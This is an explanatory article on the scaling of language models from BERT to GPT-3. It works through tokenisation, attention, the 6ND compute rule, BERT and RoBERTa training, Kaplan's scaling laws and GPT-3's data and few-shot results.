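# Scaling of foundation models from BERT and GPT-3 to Chinchilla and LLaMA

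## Parameters, tokens and training compute

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on broad data, which its makers or others then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Their examples were BERT, Google's 2018 language model; GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020; and CLIP, which relates images to text.

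Nearly all language models of this kind are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Between 2018 and 2022, the largest of them grew from about 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to more than 500 billion. Developers then began to build smaller models and train them on far more text. Understanding why requires some arithmetic about model size, the amount of text processed and training compute, as well as a way to measure how good the resulting model is.

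### One sentence through a transformer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." to compare ways of cutting text into units, called tokens. Cutting at spaces and punctuation gives six tokens, but then every place name needs its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and a word that never occurred in the training text has no entry. Cutting into single characters needs only a tiny vocabulary but gives 30 tokens, a sequence five times as long. Current models fall between these two methods, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones, so "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den" and the sentence has seven tokens.

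Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a token vocabulary, starts from characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages held 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

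The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from an embedding table, and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer performs two operations in turn.

Attention comes first, and it moves information between tokens. From each vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update "beautiful", the layer compares the query of "beautiful" with the keys of the other tokens (and its own), turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. If "Lei" and "den" match strongly, what flows into "beautiful" is mostly information about the city. In symbols:

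Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax function turns scores into weights, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, with separate matrices, so one can track grammar while another tracks what a pronoun refers to.

The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length.

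After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication and a softmax give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given "Leiden is beautiful in", a trained model might assign 30 percent to "spring", 20 percent to "summer" and a very small probability to "concrete".

The parameters are the entries of all these matrices. In the standard GPT design, each layer has four square matrices for attention (for queries, keys, values and the output) and two feed-forward matrices that are each four times as big. The number of parameters per layer is therefore 4 + 8 = 12 times the square of the vector length. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a vector length of 12,288, which gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 175 billion, and most of the difference is the embedding table.

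Training starts with arbitrary parameter values and adjusts them to reduce the loss. For one prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "summer" and the model gave it a probability of 20 percent, the loss is 1.6. A probability of 100 percent gives a loss of 0, and equal probabilities for 50,257 tokens give a loss of 10.8. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens, preferably from text they kept out of training. The method can use so much data because the next token in the text is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything.

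Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Whether a lower loss brings a particular useful or dangerous ability is a separate and much harder question. Loss also depends on the tokeniser. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their formulas change with the vocabulary, so the losses of two models with different tokenisers are not directly comparable.

### What each token may attend to

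Transformers come in three layouts, which differ mainly in the attention mask, a table of which tokens can use information from which others. The attention weight is zero for any pair the mask blocks. The word "is", the third of the seven tokens in the Leiden sentence, illustrates the difference.

In an encoder-only model such as BERT, the attention mask blocks nothing. Each of the seven tokens can draw on all seven, so "is" can use "summer", and there are 49 permitted pairs. Training the model to predict the next token would be pointless, because each token already has access to the one after it. BERT is instead trained to fill in tokens that have been hidden, as in "Leiden is ___ in summer."

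A decoder-only model such as GPT-3 lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. What the layers compute for "is" can depend on "Lei", "den" and "is" itself, but not on "summer". This leaves 28 of the 49 pairs. A single pass can therefore train the model to predict the next token at every position in the sentence. The trained model can also generate text. It predicts a token, the program appends that token to the text, and the model predicts again.

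An encoder-decoder model, such as the original transformer or Google's T5 (2019), has two stacks. Suppose the model is translating an English sentence into Dutch as "Leiden is mooi in de zomer." The encoder processes the English with no mask. The decoder produces the Dutch one token at a time, using the same backward-looking mask as GPT-3, but with an extra attention step that gives it access to the whole English sentence. It therefore predicts "zomer" from the preceding Dutch words and all of the English.

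The masks alone do not settle which layout is best, and for some years researchers used all three.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Three letters carry most of the later argument. N is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training, so a page that passes through the model three times counts three times. C is the training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For an ordinary transformer they stand in a very simple relation:

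C ≈ 6ND

The factor of 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token. Almost all the computation in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. In such a product, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the result is added to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass, from text to prediction, takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, derives its operation count from the chain rule of calculus. For every matrix, the backward pass calculates how the loss changes with the matrix's entries, which training adjusts. It also calculates how the loss changes with the matrix's inputs, which is used to compute the adjustments for the layer below. Each calculation is a matrix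 product as big as the forward one, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, bringing the total to about 6N.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

A training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations would take about ten years on a machine that continuously performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. EleutherAI, an open research collective, equates training compute with the hardware's total throughput multiplied by the training time. A developer can therefore estimate the compute from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), then divide it by a cluster's throughput to find how many weeks training will take.

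The rule omits the work of comparing queries with keys, which uses no parameters but grows with the length of the text in view. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this adds only 1.4 percent for GPT-3, which handles 2,048 tokens at a time. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, attention begins to dominate at a context about eight times the vector length, or some 64,000 tokens for a vector of 8,000 numbers. The ratio of backward to forward work can also vary. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists values from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the layer and on the number of examples processed between updates. In a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only part of the network, N has to count only the parameters that a token uses.

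Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table from the parameter count N because their curves came out cleaner without it. Excluding it lowers N by less than 1 percent for GPT-3, but by about a third for the smallest model in the same family, which has 125 million parameters. A formula fitted to small models can therefore change noticeably depending on whether embeddings are counted.

C ≈ 6ND still works as a first estimate for a large model with a moderate context. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) taught it at the University of Washington in March 2026.

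Dividing D by N gives tokens per parameter, the simplest measure of how long a model trained for its size. The ratio is 1.7 for GPT-3 and 2,400 for the 125-million-parameter model that Brown and colleagues trained on the same 300 billion tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can increase N only by reducing D, and vice versa. GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP could instead have trained a model a tenth of the size on ten times the text, which is 17.5 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or 171 tokens per parameter. The smaller model would also take a tenth of the compute to run, at 2N operations per token. The formula does not predict whether its loss would be lower. Researchers had to train models to find out, and their results changed the prevailing view more than once.

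### Changing the parameters or changing the prompt

A newly trained language model continues text, but most users want something more specific. For example, a hotel-booking site might want to sort reviews into positive and negative.

An engineer can fine-tune the model by collecting labelled reviews and training it further on them, which produces a new set of parameters that is better at this one job. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. They grant that fine-tuning gives strong benchmark scores, but they worry that a large model trained on a narrow dataset will learn accidental patterns in it and do worse on data that looks different.

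The alternative, called in-context learning, is to leave the parameters unchanged and write a prompt. The engineer types an instruction, perhaps adds a few reviews with the right answers, and puts the new review at the end. The model's continuation is the classification. Each worked example in the prompt is a "shot", so a zero-shot test has only an instruction, while a few-shot test also has some examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, since that is how many fit in its 2,048-token context window. The word "learning" may be too strong, and Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

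Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, data and some computing power, and it produces a different model that someone can store, sell or test. Prompting only requires a way to send text to the model, so many more people can put it to uses that its makers never considered and may have no way of listing in advance.

### The name and its critics

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford wanted a term for this openness to later use. They found "language model" too narrow, since the same approach works for images and proteins, and thought "general-purpose model" hid the fact that the model is unfinished until somebody adapts it. They also wanted the term to suggest danger, because hundreds of applications built on one model would all inherit its defects.

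Several researchers disliked the result. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) objected to the suggestion that language models could be the foundation of AI research as a whole. He did not object to pre-training followed by fine-tuning, which his own group at Berkeley had helped to pioneer in computer vision. He argued that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that models that have only text are "castles in the air". He also thought that universities especially should pursue a variety of approaches.

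Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, criticized the word "foundation" on engineering grounds. Programmers can build on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files with near-perfect reliability, and GPT-3 was not reliable in this way. When given a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice, it had the person drink the mixture and die. This is one completion from what they call brief experiments, so it is poor evidence of how often GPT-3 failed, but it is decent evidence that the failures were hard to foresee, which may be the worse fault in something others are to build on. They also describe GPT-3 as having a database of 175 billion words, but that figure is its number of parameters (N), which is easy to confuse with the number of training tokens (D).

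In Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang replied that they had deliberately chosen "foundation" over "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky, and that they had never claimed these models were the foundation of AI. They agreed with Malik about grounding and pointed to models that were already trained on images and video. Later developments have supported them on that point and weakened Marcus and Davis's complaint that such models have no natural way to work with databases. The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has whole chapters on language models that search, retrieve documents and call other software. The Stanford group had conceded the point about reliability from the start, writing in the original report that they could not say whether the foundation was trustworthy.

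## BERT and fine-tuning for each task, 2018–2019

In 2018, most language systems learned one task from one set of labelled examples. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) called the shortage of such examples one of the field's biggest challenges, since neural networks kept improving with millions of them. BERT learned first from unlabelled text and needed labelled examples only for fine-tuning.

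OpenAI's first GPT had followed the same plan earlier that year, with a decoder that used only the words to the left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, considered this a handicap when the whole text is already available. In "I made a bank deposit", a left-to-right model has to represent "bank" from "I made a", and the word that settles which kind of bank it is comes too late. An encoder can use both sides, but that rules out next-word prediction, so Devlin and colleagues had BERT fill in hidden words instead. (Hiding words is also called masking, but it is separate from the attention mask.)

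### Hidden words and paired sentences

One of Google's examples is "The man went to the store. He bought a gallon of milk." That is 14 tokens, counting the full stops. The training program picks 15 percent of the positions at random, here about two, which might be "store" and "gallon". It replaces each picked token with a special mask token 80 percent of the time and with a random token from the vocabulary 10 percent of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10 percent. The network might therefore receive "The man went to the ___. He bought a running of milk."

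The network processes the whole damaged text and, at each of the two chosen positions, gives a probability for every one of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. If it gives "store" 50 percent and "gallon" 10 percent, the losses are 0.69 and 2.30, an average of 1.50. The other 12 positions add nothing to the loss.

BERT's training uses a mixture of replacements because the mask token never occurs in the text that people later want to classify. If training always used the mask token, the network might learn to form good representations only where that token appears. With the mixture, any ordinary word might be a wrong one that the network has to correct, so it needs a good representation of every token. The mixture made little difference to accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. Devlin and colleagues measured 84.2 percent with the mixture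 and 84.3 percent when they used the mask token every time.

Google made a change in 2019 that helped more, which was to hide all the pieces of a word together. The original program chose tokens independently, so it could hide the "den" in "Leiden" and leave "Lei" in view, making the hidden piece easy to guess. With the data and the network unchanged, the new method raised BERT-Large's accuracy on MNLI from 86.1 to 87.1 percent, according to the notes to Google's code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020).

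BERT trained at the same time on a second task, next-sentence prediction. In half the training pairs, the second passage follows the first in the source text, as with the store and the milk. In the other half, it comes from elsewhere, such as "Penguins are flightless." A special classification token stands in front of each pair, and a small classifier uses the token's final vector to predict whether the passages belong together. If the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent, this task adds 0.11 to the loss, for a total of about 1.6 in this example. The finished model classified 97 to 98 percent of pairs correctly, which suggests that the task was too easy, since a change of subject is usually enough to identify the random passage.

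### 3.3 billion words, about 40 times

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two main sizes. BERT-Base has 12 layers, a vector length of 768 and 110 million parameters, a size they chose to match GPT. BERT-Large has 24 layers, a vector length of 1,024 and 340 million parameters. The rule of 12 times the squared vector length per layer gives 302 million parameters for BERT-Large, and most of the rest are in the embedding table.

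BERT's training text came from BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words, without lists, tables and headers). Devlin and colleagues wanted whole documents because shuffled single sentences contain no long passages to learn from. Training took 1 million steps of about 128,000 tokens each, or about 40 passes over the text. To save time, the team used sequences of 128 tokens for 90 percent of the steps and 512 tokens for the rest. The number of tokens per step stayed the same because each step had either 1,024 short sequences or 256 long ones, as Devlin explains in *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*. Each model trained for four days, with BERT-Large using 64 of Google's TPU chips.

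That makes D about 130 billion tokens, or about 380 tokens per parameter for BERT-Large. Its training compute was about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by C ≈ 6ND, roughly 1/1,200 of GPT-3's. Brown and colleagues later estimated 250 billion tokens, which would nearly double both the tokens per parameter and the compute, but the batch size and step count that Devlin and colleagues published support the estimate of 130 billion.

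BERT's ratio of 380 tokens per parameter is hard to compare with GPT-3's 1.7. Most of BERT's tokens were repeats, and the distinct text came to only about ten words per parameter. BERT also made predictions at only 15 percent of positions, so its 130 billion tokens yielded about 20 billion predictions, or 58 per parameter, whereas GPT-3 learned from nearly every token it processed. Filling a gap with text on both sides is also usually easier than predicting the next word.

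### From a pre-trained model to a grammar checker

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a set of English sentences that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. For example, "The wagon rumbled down the road" is acceptable, and "The car honked down the road" is not. BERT-Large can be fine-tuned on CoLA's roughly 8,500 training examples.

The program puts the classification token in front of "The car honked down the road" and runs the sentence through all 24 layers. It then multiplies the token's final vector of 1,024 numbers by the added output layer, a new matrix with one row for each label. This matrix has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 parameters, which start at random values, and it produces two scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. If "unacceptable" gets 50 percent, the loss is 0.69. The backward pass then adjusts the 2,048 new parameters and the 340 million old ones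 to reduce the loss.

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in batches of 32 sentences, with three passes over the labelled set. For CoLA, that comes to about 800 updates, compared with 1 million in pre-training. They tried four learning rates and kept the best. Each fine-tuning run takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

Other tasks needed equally small additions. For SQuAD, a set of 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, the new parameters were two vectors, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. The model returned the span with the highest combined score. Before BERT, question answering and grammar classification typically used separately designed networks.

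Fine-tuning was erratic on small labelled datasets. BERT-Large sometimes failed to train properly on them, so Devlin and colleagues ran several attempts and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. According to Google's code notes, repeated runs of BERT-Base from the same starting parameters can reach anywhere between 84 and 88 percent accuracy on MRPC, a paraphrase detection task with 3,600 sentence pairs.

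### GLUE, SQuAD and the effect of size

GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks that includes CoLA, MNLI and MRPC, was the main benchmark of the time. BERT-Large scored 80.5 on it, against 72.8 for GPT. On CoLA, BERT-Large scored 60.5, up from a previous best of 45.4, on a correlation measure where always giving the same answer earns 0. The gains tended to be larger on tasks with few labeled examples. Accuracy rose from 82.1 to 86.7 percent on MNLI, which has 392,000 examples, and from 61.7 to 70.1 percent on RTE, a similar task with only 2,500.

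SQuAD scores measure how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in human answers. Devlin and Chang announced that BERT had scored 93.2, above the previous best of 91.7 and the human score of 91.2. That result came from combining seven models that had extra training on another set of questions. A single model with the same extra training scored 91.8. BERT's lead over humans also depended on every question having an answer in the passage. In SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have none, BERT raised the record from 78.0 to 83.1, still below the human score of 89.5.

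BERT was trained on more text than GPT and in larger batches, so these results alone do not prove that using context from both sides helped. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained a left-to-right model of BERT-Base's size on BERT's data and compared it with a two-sided model that also had no next-sentence task. The left-to-right model scored 77.8 on SQuAD, against 87.9 for the two-sided model, and 77.5 percent on MRPC, against 86.5. On movie-review sentiment it scored only half a point lower. Two-sided context clearly mattered, but much more for locating an answer in a passage than for judging the tone of a sentence.

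The experiment with the longest influence was probably the one on model size. Devlin and colleagues trained six models, from 3 layers to 24, and fine-tuned each of them on the same tasks:

| Layers | Vector length | Loss on hidden tokens | MNLI (392,000 examples) | MRPC (3,600 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 1.76 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| 12 | 768 | 1.38 | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| 24 | 1,024 | 1.17 | 86.6% | 87.8% |

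Researchers already knew that larger models predict text better. The more surprising result was that larger models also scored higher on MRPC (last column), which has only 3,600 training examples. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters would be expected to memorise so few examples and learn nothing general from them, and earlier attempts to enlarge pre-trained models had given mixed results on such tasks. The final gain on MRPC, about one point, is small compared with the variation between runs, even though each figure averages five runs. The seven-point rise from 3 layers to 12 is much harder to dismiss as noise. Devlin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning has so few new parameters to learn from scratch that a larger model can apply what it has already learned even when the labelled set is tiny.

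In slides also titled *BERT*, Devlin described BERT's biggest effect on the field as the idea that "bigger == better, without clear limits (so far)". The largest model behind this claim had only about eight times as many parameters as the smallest. He suggested that nobody had done this kind of pre-training sooner because doing it well takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as training on the labelled task alone. A researcher in 2013 who spent a week pre-training a small network might have raised its accuracy from 80 to 80.5 percent, and reviewers would have asked why so small a gain was worth the extra computation.

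### RoBERTa and longer training

Several groups soon reported models that beat BERT, usually with a new training objective and more data at the same time. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook and the University of Washington tested how much BERT itself could improve. They kept BERT-Large's layers, vector length and hidden-word task, but dropped next-sentence prediction, used full-length sequences throughout, and enlarged the batches from 256 sequences to about 8,000. They also chose new words to hide each time a passage came up, whereas BERT's training repeated each pattern about four times. A larger vocabulary brought the parameter count to 355 million. They then added text and training time in stages.

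| Model | Text | Tokens processed | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 0.13 trillion | 86.6% | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 16 GB | 0.4 trillion | 89.0% | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 160 GB | 0.4 trillion | 89.3% | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, 300,000 steps | 160 GB | 1.3 trillion | 90.0% | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 160 GB | 2.1 trillion | 90.2% | 89.4 |

The token counts are calculated from batch size, sequence length and number of steps. They show that the largest jump in the table also reflects a good deal of extra training, since Liu and colleagues' 100,000 steps with larger batches process about three times as many tokens as BERT's million steps with smaller ones. Liu and colleagues credit the jump to their design choices because they used the same text as BERT. But when they tested those choices separately on models of BERT-Base's size, most changed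 the MNLI score by less than a point. In later slides, Devlin interpreted the paper in much the same way, as evidence that more passes help even on the same data.

When Liu and colleagues pretrained a BERT-style model on ten times as much text for the same number of steps, its MNLI score rose by only 0.3 points. Training for five times as many steps then added 0.9. They concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and expected even their longest-trained model to improve with more training. An ensemble of their models averaged 88.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, compared with 88.4 for XLNet, which used a more elaborate training objective. Much of the apparent progress from new designs may have come from more data and longer training.

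Devlin and colleagues found that removing next-sentence prediction lowered BERT's accuracy on QNLI, a question-answering task in GLUE, from 88.4 to 84.9 percent. Liu and colleagues found that removing it did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. They suspected that Devlin and colleagues had removed the task but still fed the model pairs of unrelated passages, which would have left it with less continuous text to learn from.

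RoBERTa's final run used about 5,900 training tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) later estimated the compute-optimal amount for a 400-million-parameter model at 8 to 9 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues showed that a model of fixed size keeps improving with more training, but did not test whether a larger model would have made better use of the same compute.

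### A labelled set and a copy for every task

Google released BERT's code and parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Devlin and Chang expected that most researchers who used BERT would never need to pre-train a model themselves. One expensive training run could serve thousands of people, but each of them ended up with a model that could do only one task. After fine-tuning on CoLA, for example, BERT has one output layer with two labels and cannot answer a question about a Wikipedia passage. Devlin and colleagues made a separate model for each of their 11 tasks, and 11 copies of BERT-Large have 3.7 billion parameters in total.

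Many tasks could in principle share one copy of BERT instead of each needing its own. Devlin and colleagues also tried leaving BERT-Base's parameters fixed and training a small separate network on its output vectors. On a task of finding names in news text, this scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning. However, the small network still had to learn from labelled examples. A hotel-booking site that had already sorted its reviews into positive and negative would have to pay people to label another few thousand reviews before it could use BERT to pick out complaints about noise.

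## GPT-3 and the first scaling laws, 2020

With GPT-2, OpenAI tried to do without any labelled examples. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reasoned that ordinary text contains tasks and their answers. One page in their training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds better in French, as "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" there has translated a word. They expected a large enough model trained on varied enough text to learn many such skills from next-word prediction, since being able to do a task makes the text easier to predict.

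### GPT-2 and WebText

The plan needed a wide variety of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was big enough, but Radford and colleagues found too much of it unintelligible. They used Reddit as a filter, collecting every page linked from a post that had earned at least three points ("karma") from other users. They then removed duplicates, and also Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on them. That left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText.

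OpenAI trained four decoder-only models on WebText, ranging from 117 million parameters, the size of the first GPT, to 1.5 billion. The largest, GPT-2, has 48 layers and a context of 1,024 tokens. To have it summarize a news article, the researchers put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the article and let the model continue.

GPT-2's results were uneven. It set records on seven of eight datasets that measure how well a model predicts text, without training on any of them. It scored 55 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, compared with 89 for humans. That score equalled or beat three of four earlier systems trained on 127,000 labelled answers. However, its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and removing the "TL;DR:" hint made them worse. It correctly answered only 4.1 percent of the factual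 questions in a set called Natural Questions. Radford and colleagues judged this kind of performance "far from use-able" in practice.

But larger models did better. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 46 percent for the smallest model to 55, 60 and 63 percent for the three larger ones. All four models were still improving when training stopped.

### Loss as a power law

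In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of size much more systematically, using loss instead of task scores. Their smallest model had 768 parameters, not counting embeddings, and their largest had 1.5 billion. They varied the training set from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of an enlarged WebText. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

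L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The formula for parameters applies when there is plenty of text and training continues until the loss levels off. The formula for tokens applies to a large model trained on a limited dataset, with training stopped before the model starts to memorise the data. The formula for compute applies when the model size is the best one for the compute budget, measured in petaflop/s-days (1 petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP).

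The first formula gives a loss of 2.74 for a model with 150 million parameters and 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion, which is 16 percent lower. Any tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by the same percentage, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Because the exponents are small, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much compute.

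The straight line was useful for planning because a developer could fit it to cheap models and predict the loss of one that would cost millions of dollars. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the line has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. The proportions of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers.

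### Spending ten times the compute

The RoBERTa experiments had left open whether a bigger model would have made better use of the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that it would. Larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens, so the best use of a fixed budget was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off. Their fits gave:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

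With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as large and train it on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as many tokens. (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* later gave these factors as 5.5 and 1.8.) With a thousand times the compute, the model should be 155 times as large and train on 6.5 times as many tokens.

Nearly all the extra tokens go into larger batches, which many chips can process at once. The number of training steps grows only as C^0.03, so a thousandfold increase in compute requires 23 percent more steps. This made very large models look practical to train as well as efficient.

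Kaplan and colleagues also had a separate rule for avoiding overfitting, under which a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text. Their compute rule gives it only about 2.2 times as much. The two rules can't both hold indefinitely, because at some size the recommended amount of text would be too small to prevent overfitting. The compute rule turned out to be wrong. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed in 2022 that it gave too little weight to data, partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues had set their learning rates.

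### Eight models and five sources of text

GPT-3 followed this advice. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The design was close to GPT-2's, but every other layer limited attention mostly to nearby tokens. The 2.7-billion-parameter model was more than seven times larger than RoBERTa-Large but took about as much compute to train, because it processed 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

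All eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between their scores come mostly from size. For the same reason, the series doesn't test how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. It also has a large gap at the top, where the last model is 13 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model before it. Each earlier step multiplies the size by only two or three.

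The training text came from five sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training mix | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

Books1 and Books2 are collections of books from the internet, and WebText2 is an expanded version of WebText. Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they considered better, accepting a little overfitting in exchange. A token in WebText2 therefore came up between six and seven times as often as one in Common Crawl. (The published figures for WebText2 don't quite agree. A 22 percent share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which would be about 3.5 passes through 19 billion.) More than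 half of the filtered Common Crawl went unused. Text wasn't yet scarce for models trained according to Kaplan and colleagues' advice, so developers could be selective about which text they used.

The Common Crawl data consisted of 41 monthly collections from 2016 to 2019, totaling 45 terabytes compressed. Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered pages. It scored each page between 0 and 1, and they kept the page if a random number exceeded 1 minus the score. They drew the number from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small values and occasionally a large one. With their setting, a page had a 42 percent chance of being kept if it scored 0.9, a 2.6 percent chance if it scored 0.5, and a chance of about 1 in 500 if it scored 0. They intentionally let through some text that looks nothing like Wikipedia. They also removed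 near-duplicate documents and ended up with 570 gigabytes.

They tried to remove test questions from the training text as well, but a bug left some of them in.

### A prompt in place of a labelled set

One of Brown and colleagues' tests asks the model to remove the random symbols between the letters of a word. A short prompt in their format looks like this:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
w!a/g.o!n = wagon
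s/u.m!m e/r =
```

The program feeds all three lines to the model as one piece of text, and the model predicts what comes after the last equals sign. Attention lets the vectors in the last line use information from the two solved lines above it. If the model has picked up the pattern, it gives a high probability to "summer". The next prompt can be about something else.

GPT-3 got 67 percent of these words right with 100 solved examples, 45 percent with one example, and 8 percent with only an instruction. Larger models made much better use of the same prompt. With 100 examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got 27 percent and the 125-million-parameter model got 0.1 percent.

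To classify texts, such as the hotel-booking site's reviews, the program picks the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. Brown and colleagues preferred meaningful labels such as "True" and "False" to 0 and 1, presumably because the words themselves carry information about the task.

Few-shot results usually depend on more labelled data than the prompt contains. When a task had a separate development set, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of prompt examples on it and kept the number that scored best.

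### Scores by model size

The four tests below show how differently tasks responded to size. Each cell gives the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot score.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 / 22.0 / 22.0 | 4.2 / 4.2 / 7.0 | 40.6 / 54.4 / 50.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 / 58.3 / 57.0 | 19.7 / 26.5 / 32.1 | 49.6 / 57.8 / 60.0 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
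| 13 billion | 72.5 / 69.0 / 81.3 | 41.8 / 51.3 / 57.5 | 54.4 / 64.3 / 66.9 | 1.4 / 15.4 / 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 / 72.5 / 86.4 | 64.3 / 68.0 / 71.2 | 58.2 / 68.9 / 73.2 | 34.2 / 65.5 / 80.4 |

Results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, show how examples in the prompt can help. GPT-2's errors were mostly words that could have continued the passage but not ended it, and Radford and colleagues added a filter to exclude them. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____". Several solved examples indicated that the answer was always exactly one word. With them, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent, 18 points above the previous record. However, one example gave lower accuracy than none at every model size, and the new format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points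 regardless of the number of examples.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent answering from its parameters alone, while a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0 percent. This is probably the result that best supports the case for size, since a bigger model can store more facts. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored only 29.9 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for the same search system.

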